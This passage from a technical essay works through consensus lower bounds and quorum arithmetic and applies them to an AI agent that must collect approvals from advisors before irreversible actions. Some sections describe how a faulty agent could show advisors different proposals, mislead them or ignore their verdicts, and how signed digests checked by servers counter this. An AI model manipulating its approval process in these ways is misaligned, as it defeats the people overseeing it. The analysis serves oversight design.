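The counting argument covers only protocols that decide by collecting q votes. Dwork and colleagues proved that having members sign every message doesn't help a protocol do better in a partially synchronous network.

Suppose a protocol solved consensus among n ≤ 3f members, f of them Byzantine. We can divide the members into three groups, P, Q and R, each with at least one member and at most f, and consider three runs.

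| Run | Inputs | Faulty group | Messages | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 0 | R is dead from the start | Prompt between P and Q | P and Q decide 0 |
| B | All 1 | P is dead from the start | Prompt between Q and R | Q and R decide 1 |
| C | P has 0, R has 1 | Q is Byzantine | Very slow between P and R, otherwise prompt | P decides 0, R decides 1 |

In run A, P and Q must decide without R, because the protocol must survive f faults. They must decide 0, because R might be alive but slow, in which case every member would be honest and have started with 0. Run B is the same with the values swapped.

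In run C, the members of Q treat P exactly as they did in run A and treat R exactly as they did in run B. Messages between P and R take longer than either group needed to decide in the first two runs. P can't tell run C from run A, so it decides 0, and R likewise can't tell run C from run B, so it decides 1. Even if the network starts delivering messages promptly after that, the honest members have already decided different values.

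Q's members don't need to forge signatures, because they sign only their own statements. P and R could expose Q by comparing these contradictory statements, but both have decided by the time their messages reach each other. If delays had a known limit, P could have waited to hear from R before deciding.

For crash faults, there is no group like Q, because a member that only crashes can't support both sides. The proof then needs only two groups of at most f members, and works like the earlier example of two pairs of processes that can't hear from each other. This rules out n ≤ 2f. Dwork and colleagues set out the smallest possible groups for several kinds of fault:

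| Kind of fault | Known limit on delays | Limit unknown, or holds only eventually | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members crash | Any number of faults | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Members lose some of the messages they send or receive | Any number of faults | 2f + 1 | Impossible |
| Members are Byzantine, with signatures | Any number of faults | 3f + 1 | Impossible |
| Members are Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | Impossible |

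"Impossible" means that no deterministic protocol can tolerate even one crash. The entry for signatures and known delays holds only if the validity condition is lenient or a designated sender has signed the inputs. If members start with unsigned inputs and validity must hold even when some members lie, the group needs 2f + 1 members, as in the earlier divided-army case.

Dwork and colleagues also considered a network that delivers messages on time but whose members run at speeds with no known limit. Signatures do help in that case, because with them 2f + 1 members are enough. So the extra f members are needed because no one knows how late a message can be, and slow members alone don't make them necessary.

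Coin tosses help a group finish in an asynchronous network, but they don't reduce the number of honest members it needs. Bracha and Toueg found in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* that, for protocols that terminate with probability 1, a group of seven needs at least four working members if the others can only crash, and at least five if they can lie.

The three-group proof also works when safety and liveness have different fault limits. Let P and R each have at most t_L members and Q at most t_S. Runs A and B then require only that the protocol stays live when t_L members are dead, and run C requires only that it stays safe when t_S members lie. The contradiction therefore arises whenever n ≤ 2t_L + t_S, for any t_L of at least one. For seven members, no protocol can improve one guarantee in the middle rows of the first table without weakening the other.

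### Choosing the two limits separately

Lamport's *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus* (2002) states this limit as N > 2F + M, where N is the number of voting members, F is the number that can fail without preventing progress, and M is the number that can be malicious without endangering safety. Like Dwork and colleagues, Lamport required progress only if the network eventually delivers messages on time. Until then, researchers had considered only M = 0, for crashes, and M = F, for Byzantine faults. He pointed out that F and M are in principle independent, so a designer could choose M smaller than F if malicious faults are rare, or larger if safety is more important than liveness.

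Lamport called his theorem "approximate" because it has exceptions. For example, the formula requires three voters to survive one crash, but two can be enough if there are only three processes: one that proposes and votes, one that votes and learns the result, and one that proposes and learns the result. *Lower Bounds for Asynchronous Consensus* (Lamport, 2004), a later paper with the same title, contains proofs for non-Byzantine failures and allows for such exceptions.

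Fast decisions can also require more voters. The fastest useful protocol takes two message delays, one for the proposal to reach the voters and one for their votes to go directly to whoever needs the result. If the protocol must be this fast for several competing proposers even when e voters have failed, Lamport's bound rises to N > 2e + F + 2M. With e, F and M all equal to 1, the group needs six voters instead of four. Four are still enough if the protocol only has to be this fast when every voter works.

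UpRight lets its operator set separate failure limits for liveness and safety. According to *Upright Cluster Services*, a set of notes on its design, u is the total number of failures the system can survive and stay live, and r is the number of those that can be "commission failures" while it stays safe. In a commission failure, a member sends something wrong rather than failing to send something. Normally u is at least r. By Lamport's bound, such a group needs at least 2u + r + 1 members. An operator who expects up to two failures, at most one of them a commission failure, therefore needs six machines instead of the seven needed if both could be.

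*Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) introduces "alive-but-corrupt" faults, in which a member attacks safety but not liveness. Such a member would help to cheat somebody but otherwise keeps voting. Suppose four of seven members are corrupt in this way and the group requires six votes. The group stays safe despite the four liars, and it stays live because all seven still vote. It would stay live even if one of the four went silent. The group therefore tolerates a corrupt majority, which would be impossible if all four could go silent.

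This relies on the designer's guess that corrupt members want the system to keep running. That guess is plausible for members that earn fees only while it runs, but wrong for an attacker who wants to shut it down.

The two parts of safety, agreement and validity, can also have different limits. *Multi-Threshold Asynchronous Reliable Broadcast and Consensus* (Hirt, Kastrati and Liu-Zhang, 2021) gives agreement, validity and termination separate limits t_c, t_v and t_t. It shows that consensus in an asynchronous network, up to a small probability of failure, requires two conditions, which together are also sufficient. The group size n must be larger than 2t_t plus the greater of t_c and t_v, and it must also be larger than 2t_v + t_t.

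If a group of seven must be able to decide when one member doesn't answer, agreement can hold with up to four liars, but validity with only up to two. Validity requires the group to decide "no" if all the honest members start with "no". Since the group has to decide after hearing from six members, the honest ones must outnumber the liars among those six, and three liars could force a tie. Even if all seven always answer, validity holds with only up to three liars, while agreement holds with up to six. A larger quorum therefore protects a group much better against contradicting itself than against agreeing on the wrong thing.

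### Letting each recipient choose

The people who act on the result of a vote often aren't the members who voted. A shop that sells a car for cryptocurrency needs to know that the payment is final, but it doesn't run the blockchain. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* lets such clients choose how many votes to wait for, while the members use one fixed quorum. It guarantees that any two clients commit to the same value if both make correct assumptions about faults, even if their assumptions differ.

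Neu, Sridhar and colleagues (2023) explain in *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* why many payers would prefer safety. A liveness failure is complete only if the system excludes a transaction forever, so operators can still fix it by removing the bad replicas, but a double payment has already happened by the time anyone notices. They also warn that in June 2023 a single organisation, Lido, controlled more than a third of Ethereum's replicas, so one technical or security failure there could have pushed the number of faulty replicas past the usual limit.

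In the 2019 design, the replicas' own quorum is a fraction q of all replicas, and client k waits for votes from a fraction q_k. The client's decision is live if at most a fraction 1 − q_k of the replicas are silent, and safe if at most q_k + q − 1 are Byzantine. Safety depends on the overlap between the client's large quorum and the replicas' smaller one. Even a client that waits for every replica can tolerate at most a fraction q of Byzantine replicas, because the replicas may later switch to a different value with only q of the votes.

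Neu and colleagues remove this weakness by adding one more round of voting. Once the ordinary protocol produces a result, each honest replica votes for it again and never afterwards votes for anything inconsistent with it, whatever the rest of the system does. Clients count only these final votes. Two clients who use the same q_k can now conflict only if there are two large quorums, which overlap in at least 2q_k − 1 of the replicas. With q = 2/3, the two designs compare as follows.

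| Votes the client waits for | Silent replicas that liveness survives | Byzantine replicas that safety survives, 2019 design | Byzantine replicas that safety survives, Neu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 75% | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 57% | 80% |
| 100% | 0% | 67% | 100% |

For each level of liveness, the last column is as high as the general limit allows. Different clients of the same system can use different rows, and the same person can use one row for a small payment and another for a large one. But two clients can rely on seeing the same history only if the number of Byzantine replicas is within both of their limits, so a cautious client can still disagree with a careless one.

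Ethereum's replicas already never revisit blocks they treat as final, to save computation. This amounts to the permanent lock, so clients can adopt the new rule without any change to the replicas. Neu and colleagues applied the rule to a million of Ethereum's twelve-second time slots from March to July 2023. The extra round added about 4¼ minutes to the average wait, even for clients who wanted no more safety than before. Much higher levels of safety then added only a little more time.

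### What changes the rate of exchange

In some settings, requiring one more vote lets a group tolerate two more liars but one fewer silent member. The ratio depends on how reliably messages arrive, who has to be convinced, and whether members can cast conflicting votes.

*Multi-Threshold Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Momose and Ren, 2021) uses four fault limits, one each for safety and liveness when messages arrive on time and when they don't. One of the paper's protocols stays safe with up to 2n/3 Byzantine members out of n when messages are on time, and tolerates n/3 in the other three cases. A classic partially synchronous protocol tolerates n/3 in all four, so the newer protocol adds safety when messages are on time without lowering any other limit.

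Claims that a protocol survives 99% dishonest members need careful reading, because there are also proofs that no protocol can tolerate 50%, apparently under the same conditions. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* (Sridhar, Tas and colleagues, 2024) explains the apparent conflict by differences between clients. Some clients watch the system all the time and others only now and then, and some pass on the messages they receive while others only listen. The results below show what is possible for each kind of client if message delays have a known limit and the voting members, or validators, never go offline. In them, "99%" stands for any proportion short of everyone, and "49%" for any short of half.

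| Clients | Dishonest validators that safety and liveness can survive |
|---|---|
| Always online, pass on messages | 99% for both |
| Sometimes offline, pass on messages | 99% for safety and 49% for liveness, or the reverse |
| Only listen | Any two proportions that add up to less than 100% |

The last row follows from a short argument. If the system has to keep going when 30% of the validators are silent, the other 70% must be able to convince a client by themselves. If all of those 70% are dishonest, they can create two conflicting histories and show one to each of two clients who don't communicate. The system therefore can't stay safe if 70% of the validators are dishonest. Clients who pass on what they receive get better guarantees because they can discover the conflict.

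The figures of 99% and 49% depend on these assumptions. If validators may go offline too, clients who are sometimes offline can no longer have 99% for safety together with 49% for liveness, although the reverse is still possible. If the limit on delays holds only eventually, the type of client makes no difference, and the rate is again two for one.

*Optimal Sharding for Scalable Blockchains with Deconstructed SMR* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) divides a blockchain's work into tasks with different voting requirements. Putting transactions in order requires t_S + 2t_L < 1, where t_S is the fraction of members that can be dishonest without breaking safety and t_L is the fraction that can be silent without stopping progress. The factor of two comes from equivocation, since a dishonest member can vote for two conflicting orders. Storing transactions and executing them in an order that is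 already fixed requires only t_S + t_L < 1. These tasks involve no rival proposals, so each quorum needs to contain an honest member but doesn't have to share one with every other quorum. With seven members and five required votes, such a task stays safe with up to four liars, while ordering stays safe with up to two. Both keep making progress with up to two silent members.

Zhang and colleagues show how much this matters in a system of 1,000 machines, a quarter of them Byzantine, randomly assigned to groups of 72. Each group should stay safe with up to 57% Byzantine members. Under the rule for ordering, such a group stays live only if at most about 21% of its members are Byzantine, but the average group contains 25%. An earlier system called Gearbox followed that rule, and a new group had only a 34% chance of being live. Under the rule for the other tasks, a group can stay live with up to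 about 43% Byzantine members, and a new group has a 99.99% chance of being live. Their system, Arete, therefore uses one large group for ordering and small groups for the other tasks.

### The odds at a one per cent fault rate

Limits such as t_S and t_L don't show how likely a group is to exceed them. Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, therefore give each machine a probability of being faulty and add up the probabilities of all the combinations of faulty and honest machines that a protocol survives. They call a combination safe if no order of messages could make the honest machines disagree, and live if the honest machines eventually commit every request under any order.

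Take PBFT with four replicas, each of which is faulty with probability 1%. It waits for three votes, so t_S and t_L are both 1. The chance that at most one replica is faulty is

0.99⁴ + 4 × 0.01 × 0.99³ = 0.99941,

so the group is safe with probability 99.94%, and live with the same probability.

With five replicas, PBFT waits for four votes. Liveness still survives only one fault, but t_S rises to 2 × 4 − 5 − 1 = 2. The chance of three or more faults among five is

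10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ = 0.00000985,

so the group is safe with probability 99.9990%. The chance of at most one fault is 0.99⁵ + 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴, which makes it live with probability 99.90%. Frank and colleagues report the same figures, along with those for larger groups.

| Replicas | Required votes | t_S | t_L | Safe | Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 99.94% | 99.94% |
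| 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 99.9990% | 99.90% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 99.99993% | 99.995% |

Adding a fifth replica to a group of four makes an unsafe combination of faults about 60 times less likely, but makes a combination that blocks progress about 1.7 times more likely. The usual rule doesn't capture this difference, because both groups tolerate f = 1. Five replicas are also safer than seven. Both groups stay safe with two Byzantine replicas, but a group of seven has more members that could become the third.

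Requiring all five votes would give up much more liveness for more safety. The group would be unsafe only if all five replicas were faulty, which has a one in ten billion chance. But any single fault would stop the group, and the chance of at least one is 4.9%. With seven replicas and seven required votes, the chance of a stall rises to 6.8%.

The calculation also suggests that the choice of voters can matter as much as their number. Raft is a protocol that tolerates only crashes. With seven machines that each fail with probability 8%, it is safe and live with probability 99.88%. Replacing three of them with machines that fail with probability 1% raises this only to 99.98%, because Raft treats all machines alike and may store data only on the less reliable ones. Frank and colleagues calculate that the data would survive with probability 99.994% if every quorum had to include at least one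 of the reliable machines.

These percentages are pessimistic about PBFT's safety because they assume that every faulty replica could send false messages, although most machines fail by crashing. Frank and colleagues cite an annual failure rate of 4% for servers, against about 0.01% at Google for processors that silently compute wrong results. An unsafe combination of faulty replicas also makes disagreement possible, not certain, because those replicas would still have to cause it.

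But the calculation also assumes that replicas fail independently, which makes the figures optimistic, and this probably matters more. Frank and colleagues themselves report that real faults cluster around software updates and newly discovered vulnerabilities. The figure of 99.9990% for five replicas depends on three simultaneous faults being a rare coincidence, so it would be far too high if one faulty update could reach all five.

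## Do these limits bind one agent that asks several advisors?

The agent that wants to delete an archive decides alone. Its advisors answer "approve" or "refuse", but they don't have to agree with each other or find out what the agent did. Consensus is hard because several honest members decide separately and must not contradict each other. Here only the agent decides, so neither the generals' bound nor the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson applies directly to it. Some of the same numbers still come up when a designer chooses how many approvals to require, but they follow from counting votes.

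### What changes with a single decider

The proof about three generals reaches a contradiction because one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. Suppose only Lieutenant 1 has troops, and Lieutenant 2 just reports what the commander told him. Lieutenant 1 can obey the commander and ignore the report. This is correct if the commander is loyal. If he is a traitor, the order may be bad, but no other lieutenant is doing the opposite. So three generals can cope with one traitor if only one lieutenant has to act.

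The theorem about asynchronous systems does not apply for a similar reason. An agent with two advisors, one of whom may crash, could follow the recommendation of whichever answers first. This is a poor rule, because one dishonest advisor could get the archive deleted, but it always produces a decision, however slow the network is. Either outcome is possible, and the agent never makes two different decisions, so the rule meets the conditions that Fischer and colleagues place on the decision itself.

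The rule cannot survive a crash of the agent. Their proof lets the process that the outcome depends on stop sending messages, and relies on the others to decide without it. Here that process has to be the agent, since no one else's messages settle anything, and no one else is supposed to decide if the agent stops. The company may restart the agent later and let it continue from its stored votes.

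The derivations below therefore assume an agent that follows its own rules and keeps running. It has n advisors, at most f of them faulty. Faulty advisors may lie or stay silent. Each honest advisor eventually sends one answer, but there is no limit on how long this takes. The agent knows who sent each answer and counts only one per advisor. It reaches a verdict by acting as soon as it has k approvals or dropping the proposal as soon as it has r refusals, whichever happens first.

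### Three meanings of a safe approval

A designer may want k approvals to show that at least one honest advisor approved. Up to f of the approvals may come from faulty advisors, so at least k − f come from honest ones. This number is at least one if

k ≥ f + 1.

*Behind the Last Line of Defense* (2020) describes a way to protect a computer chip against faults and intruders, and it uses this rule for operations inside the chip. Replicas vote on each system call, which needs f + 1 matching votes so that it can't succeed without a correct replica's vote. PBFT clients apply the same rule to replies.

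The agent must also be able to collect k approvals for a proposal that every honest advisor supports. If the faulty advisors say nothing, only n − f answers arrive, so k can be at most n − f. Combining the two conditions gives f + 1 ≤ k ≤ n − f, which is possible only if

n ≥ 2f + 1.

With five advisors, two of them faulty, three approvals are enough. But if one honest advisor mistakenly approves along with the two faulty ones, the agent may delete the archive even though the other two honest advisors think it shouldn't.

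A stricter designer may want most of the honest advisors to have approved. In the worst case, all f faulty advisors approve, and the remaining k − f approvals have to be more than half of the n − f honest advisors:

k − f > (n − f)/2, which is the same as k > (n + f)/2.

If fewer than f advisors are faulty, the condition is easier to meet. Combining the condition with k ≤ n − f gives (n + f)/2 < n − f, or n > 3f. So this kind of approval takes at least 3f + 1 advisors, as many as Byzantine consensus in a partially synchronous network. The numbers match because quorums in consensus must share an honest member, and any two groups that each contain most of the honest members do. But consensus needs this overlap to prevent conflicting decisions, while a single agent needs at least 3f + 1 advisors only if its designer wants approval from most of the honest ones.

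The third possible meaning is that no honest advisor objected. If the agent acts before everyone has answered, an honest advisor's refusal may still be on its way. Dropping the proposal at the first refusal doesn't solve this, because that refusal may arrive after the agent has acted. So k must equal n, and one silent advisor is enough to prevent the action.

For seven advisors, two of them faulty, the choices are as follows.

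| What an approval shows | Approvals required (k) | Honest approvals guaranteed, out of 5 | Silent advisors the agent can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one honest advisor approved | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Most honest advisors approved | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| No honest advisor objected | 7 | 5 | 0 |

None of this guarantees that the action is good, since honest advisors can be wrong. He and Yu (2026) account for these errors in *The Honest Quorum Problem*. They let e be the largest number of honest advisors who might approve the same bad proposal, and u the largest number who might fail to approve a good one, for instance because they refuse it or answer too late. Both limits hold only with some stated probability, which the designer has to estimate from tests. When they hold, a bad proposal can get at most f + e approvals, and a good one will get at least n − f − u. The agent can tell them apart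 if f + e < k ≤ n − f − u, which requires n > 2f + e + u.

With f = 2 and e = u = 1, this takes seven advisors and k = 4. If the approvals must also rule out two conflicting decisions, He and Yu's second condition, n > 3f + 2u, raises the number to nine. They also consider treating mistaken advisors as Byzantine, which gives 3(f + e) + 1, or ten advisors, and describe this as deliberately pessimistic. It requires more advisors than honest mistakes call for, because an advisor who misjudges a proposal still tells everyone the same thing.

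He and Yu's liveness guarantee covers only good proposals. Their rule has no refusal threshold, so a bad proposal fails to collect enough approvals. They don't treat this failure as proof that the proposal is bad. The system then abstains or passes the question on. An agent that must always either act or drop the proposal needs a further condition.

### When the agent always reaches a verdict

Suppose the agent has no clock, and the f faulty advisors stay silent. The other n − f advisors all answer, but their honest opinions may differ. The agent stalls if it ends up with at most k − 1 approvals and at most r − 1 refusals. Some split of the honest votes leads to this whenever

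n − f ≤ (k − 1) + (r − 1).

To make a stall impossible, n − f must be at least one larger than the right-hand side. Rearranging gives

k + r ≤ n − f + 1.

Faulty advisors can hinder the agent's progress most by staying silent, because any answer adds to the approvals or the refusals, which can only bring a verdict closer.

The easiest way to meet the condition is to set r = 1, which leaves k ≤ n − f, as before. But then one faulty advisor can kill any proposal by refusing it. If the faulty advisors must not be able to approve or refuse a proposal by themselves, k and r must each be at least f + 1. Their sum is then at least 2f + 2, so

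2f + 2 ≤ n − f + 1, which gives n ≥ 3f + 1.

For f = 2, this means seven advisors. The table compares groups of six and seven at the smallest permissible thresholds, k = r = 3, when both faulty advisors are silent.

| Advisors | Honest votes | Approvals | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 approve, 2 refuse | 2 | 2 | Stall |
| 7 | 3 approve, 2 refuse | 3 | 2 | The agent acts |
| 7 | 2 approve, 3 refuse | 2 | 3 | The agent drops the proposal |

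With seven advisors, at least three of the five honest ones must vote the same way. With six, the designer could remove the stall by lowering k to 2, but then two faulty advisors could have the archive deleted. Lowering r to 2 instead would let them block everything the agent proposed.

With six advisors, no better rule for evaluating the answers would help. When two have approved, two have refused and two are silent, the agent can't wait any longer, because the silent ones may be faulty. But they may also be honest and slow. In that case, the four honest advisors may all oppose the deletion, if the two who approved are faulty, or all favour it, if the two who refused are faulty. The agent sees the same answers in both cases, so either verdict could be one that only faulty advisors support. A coin toss would end the wait, but in one of these cases it would give the wrong verdict at least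 half the time. The advisors could prevent the split by conferring until the honest ones agreed, but they would then be solving consensus among themselves, and the theorem about asynchronous systems would apply to their discussion.

With seven advisors, the agent is sure to reach a verdict, but the verdict may still depend on which messages arrive first. Suppose one honest advisor approves the deletion by mistake, the other four refuse, and the two faulty advisors approve. With k = r = 3, the agent deletes the archive if the three approvals arrive before the third refusal. This can happen despite four honest refusals because the threshold guarantees only that at least one honest advisor approved.

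For an irreversible action, a designer may therefore require approval from most honest advisors before the agent acts, and at least one honest refusal before it drops the proposal. The first requirement means k > (n + f)/2, and the second means r ≥ f + 1. With r = f + 1, the condition for a verdict becomes k ≤ n − 2f. Both bounds on k can hold only if (n + f)/2 < n − 2f, which gives n > 5f. For f = 2, the agent needs at least 11 advisors, and with 11 it would use k = 7 and r = 3.

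The smallest groups that always reach a verdict without a clock are these.

| What an approval must show | What a refusal must show | Advisors needed | For f = 1 | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One honest advisor approved | Nothing: one refusal is enough | 2f + 1 | 3 | 5 |
| One honest advisor approved | One honest advisor refused | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Most honest advisors approved | Nothing: one refusal is enough | 3f + 1 | 4 | 7 |
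| Most honest advisors approved | One honest advisor refused | 5f + 1 | 6 | 11 |
| No honest advisor objected | Anything | Impossible | – | – |

### Unanimity needs a clock

The last row covers the agent with four advisors that acts only if all four approve. Setting k = n in the condition for a verdict gives

n + r ≤ n − f + 1, or r ≤ 1 − f.

If even one advisor may be faulty, r can be at most zero, so the agent would drop every proposal before anyone refused it. When three advisors have approved and the fourth is silent, the agent has no refusals to count, so it can't meet any threshold above zero.

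Adding advisors doesn't help either, since k grows with n. A group of 100 advisors that must all approve can stall just as a group of four can, and in practice it probably stalls more often because more members might not answer.

A deadline removes the condition on k + r. If a clock that nobody can stop wakes the agent after, say, 24 hours, the agent can reach a verdict then, whatever votes are missing. If the default is to drop the proposal, the agent can use k = r = 3 with six advisors, or require unanimity, without waiting forever. It still needs k ≥ f + 1 to prevent the faulty advisors from approving something alone, and k ≤ n − f if good proposals are to pass when f advisors are silent. Under a unanimous rule, one silent advisor can therefore defeat every proposal.

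The generals need synchronised clocks, because generals who stop waiting at different times may act differently, but the agent only needs its own clock to advance. If an approval arrives an hour after the deadline, the agent may have dropped a good proposal, but it hasn't deleted anything without permission, provided it treats silence as a reason not to act.

### How the agent's problem can turn back into consensus

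The company may run two copies of the agent so that one can continue if the other fails. Both receive answers from the same seven advisors, three of whom approve and four refuse. With k = r = 3, one copy may receive the three approvals first and delete the archive, while the other receives three refusals first and reports that the archive is staying.

The designer could try to choose thresholds that make this impossible. One copy needs k approvals and the other needs r refusals, so at least k + r − n advisors must have given both answers. Honest advisors give only one answer, so the copies can't reach opposite verdicts if this number is larger than f:

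k + r ≥ n + f + 1.

For seven advisors and f = 2, k + r would have to be at least 10, but it can be at most 6 if each copy must always reach a verdict without a clock. Even if faulty advisors only crash and never give two answers, k + r must be at least 8, which is still above 6. The two requirements conflict for any number of advisors once f is at least one. One would expect this from the theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, since the copies are now several processes that must make the same decision, and any one of them may crash. They need their own consensus protocol to settle which verdict counts. The limits on group size then apply to the number of copies, and adding more advisors doesn't help.

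The advisors also need consensus if they have to carry out the decision themselves. Suppose the archive is spread over four servers, each advisor controls one of them, and a partly deleted archive is useless, so the advisors must either all delete their parts or all keep them. This is the transaction commit problem, and it has the window of vulnerability again, because an advisor that approves and then loses contact with the agent doesn't know whether to delete its part.

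Conflicting actions are a problem even if nobody copies the agent. Suppose one agent asks to delete the archive and another asks to move it to a new server. If three approvals are enough, three of the seven advisors can permit the deletion while three others permit the move. A single agent handling both requests could record what it had done and ignore the second permission. Two agents can't rely on such a record, and neither can storage servers that carry out any action presented with enough signed approvals.

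To exclude conflicting permissions, each honest advisor must approve at most one of the two actions, and any two sets of k approvals must have more than f advisors in common. This is the quorum condition again, 2k − n > f, which gives k = 5 for seven advisors. He and Yu show that only Byzantine advisors count toward f here, because an honest advisor who wrongly approves the deletion doesn't then approve the move as well. Requiring five approvals prevents the two actions from both going ahead, but it doesn't ensure that either does. If three honest advisors prefer to delete the archive and two prefer to move it, neither proposal gets five approvals unless a faulty advisor helps or somebody changes their mind. Getting the advisors to settle on one action is a consensus problem, with the same difficulties about termination.

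### An agent that shows advisors different proposals

The count is valid only if all the advisors judged the same proposal. A faulty agent could tell four advisors that it wants to delete a duplicate and three others that it wants to delete the original. If all seven approve, only three of the approvals are for deleting the original.

This puts the agent in the position of the traitorous commander. In the reliable computers that Lamport and colleagues describe, the "commander" is the unit that supplies the processors' input, and the users of the outputs may take the majority vote themselves. An agent that writes the proposal and counts the approvals fills both roles.

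The advisors can receive different proposals even if nobody is dishonest. Lamport and colleagues point out that two processors may read different times from a working clock if they read it while it is advancing. Similarly, advisors who open a shared document at different moments while the agent is editing it can approve different texts.

Signatures help here as they did for the generals. The agent numbers each proposal, signs it and sends the same signed copy to every advisor. If two advisors compare their copies and find different texts with the same number and the agent's signature, they know that the agent is at fault. But if each advisor talks only to the agent, the agent can send them different texts with genuine signatures and no one will notice.

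Alternatively, each advisor can sign an approval that names the exact text it read. In He and Yu's scheme, each approval includes a digest of the proposal (a short code computed from its contents) and identifies the state of the system and the evidence the advisor examined. Approvals count together only if all of these match. In the example with the duplicate and the original, the agent would have four approvals for one deletion and three for the other, so with k = 5 it could carry out neither. The same check prevents the agent from combining approvals given on Monday with others given on Friday, after the archive had changed.

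Something other than the agent has to perform this check, because a faulty agent could ignore the result. For example, the storage servers could verify the approvals themselves before deleting anything. The threshold would then hold even if the agent were dishonest, although the agent could still fail to propose anything useful.

Even with this check, the agent can give all its advisors the same misleading description. Lamport and colleagues note that a solution to the generals' problem only ensures that the processors use the same input, which may still be meaningless if the input device is faulty. For an important input, they recommend several separate devices, such as more than one radar. Similarly, an advisor could look at the archive directly instead of relying on the agent's description.

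### Is a wrong answer a crash?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use voting to make language models more reliable, and claim to need only 2f + 1 models to tolerate f faults. Their system divides a task into small steps and has several models, five by default, carry out each step separately. A "Voting Judge" groups answers that mean the same thing and accepts the largest group if it contains at least 60% of the answers. Otherwise it asks for four more answers at a time, up to a total of 13.

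Patel and colleagues explain the lower number by treating wrong answers as crash faults. They argue that Byzantine consensus needs 3f + 1 members but protocols for crash faults need only 2f + 1, and that language models make mistakes without trying to defeat the vote. They also assume that the models' wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

This explanation doesn't work, because a crashed member sends nothing, while a mistaken model sends a wrong answer. If models could only crash, every answer that arrived would be correct, so the Voting Judge could accept the first one and f + 1 models would be enough. Crash-tolerant consensus protocols use 2f + 1 members for a different reason, to stop two parts of a group from deciding separately when they can't communicate. This can't happen to the Voting Judge, because it alone counts the answers.

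Still, 2f + 1 is the right number of models for the Voting Judge. Patel and colleagues require each step to have exactly one correct answer, so if at most f of the 2f + 1 models are wrong, at least f + 1 give the correct answer and outvote the others. This holds even if an attacker controls the f wrong models and makes them all give the same false answer.

*Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) had already applied this argument to ordinary servers. Agreeing on the order of clients' requests takes the usual 3f + 1 servers, but once the order is fixed, 2g + 1 servers can execute the requests even if g of them are Byzantine. The correct servers all produce the same reply, so a client can trust any reply that g + 1 servers send. To tolerate one fault in each group, the system needs four servers for ordering but only three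 for execution, which are usually the expensive ones. The Voting Judge is in the client's position, and since one program hands out the steps, no group has to agree on their order.

By the same reasoning, 2f + 1 advisors are enough for an agent that collects approvals if every proposal has one right answer and every honest advisor finds it. All n − f honest votes then fall on the same side, so k and r only have to be at most n − f each, and k = r = f + 1 works with n = 2f + 1. The earlier calculation needed f more advisors because honest advisors may disagree. They will agree on whether an invoice adds up, but may disagree on whether the company will ever need an old archive again. Patel and colleagues found that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or required knowledge that none of the models had.

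With five models, Patel and colleagues' system could accept an answer as soon as three matched, even if the other two never replied. But they give its delay as that of the slowest model, so one model that never answers could hold it up unless something else cuts the wait short. Their published pseudocode can also stall. The loop continues as long as the number of answers is at most 13. If 13 answers are split seven to six, the larger group falls short of 60%, the program requests zero further answers and the loop starts again. The next line forces a decision at the maximum, which shows that they meant the loop to end there.

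The number 2f + 1 also does not indicate how often more than f models will be wrong. Patel and colleagues calculate that if each of five models errs 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least three are wrong in about 0.12% of cases. They report reducing the error rate to 3.4 per million by requesting more answers when the vote is close. But three matching answers out of five meet the 60% threshold, so if three models make the same mistake, the Voting Judge accepts their answer without requesting more.

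Independence matters here, though it didn't matter for the count. Patel and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.08 between the errors of different model families. Their formula for correlated errors gives an upper limit of about 0.08 × 5%, or 4,000 errors per million. The true rate may be much lower, but the formula doesn't support a figure of 3.4 per million. Yet they state that the system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. At that correlation, the same formula gives an error rate of almost 5%, hardly better than a single model.

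## What can the agent do when approvals stop coming?

An agent that needs approval from all four of its advisors and has no clock will wait forever if one of them goes silent. Its designer can give it a deadline and a default decision, let it replace or discount silent advisors, let it learn from experience which advisors to follow, or have it hand the decision to a mentor. Each remedy also introduces a new way for the agent to go wrong.

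| Remedy | What it adds | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A deadline with a default | A clock, and an answer chosen in advance | The default is the wrong answer |
| Replacing or discounting silent advisors | A rule for changing whose votes count | Honest advisors who lose contact also lose their votes |
| Learning from outcomes | Knowledge of who was right before | No advisor is always right, or nobody finds out the truth |
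| Deferring to a mentor | A trusted party who chooses the action | The mentor is mistaken or doesn't answer |

### Stopping is not always safe

Engineers distinguish between fail-safe and fail-operational systems. A fail-safe system can stop without doing harm. For example, a railway signal can turn red when it breaks, so that the trains stop. A fail-operational system can't stop safely while it is in use. An aeroplane can't switch off its controls in mid-air, so it carries spare computers that keep flying it when one fails.

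Whether an agent can safely stop depends on what happens if it drops the proposal. If it doesn't delete an old archive, the company pays for some extra storage and can ask again next week. If it doesn't close a leaking valve, the leak continues, so declining is not a safe default. The generals' default order, RETREAT, also assumes that retreating does less harm than attacking the city alone.

A designer could instead make the agent act when the deadline passes, but then silence counts as approval. Suppose two of seven advisors are faulty, three refusals stop a proposal, and the agent otherwise acts after 24 hours. If all five honest advisors refuse, an attacker who delays three of their messages for a day leaves the agent with only two refusals, and it acts without any approvals. If the agent defaulted to not acting, the same attacker could only block good proposals.

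The agent often has a third option, which is to take a smaller action that the company can undo. For example, it could close the valve for an hour, tell everyone it has done so, and ask again. An attacker could still cause an unwanted closure, but only a short one. This option doesn't help when the action has no reversible version.

### Telling an agent to quit

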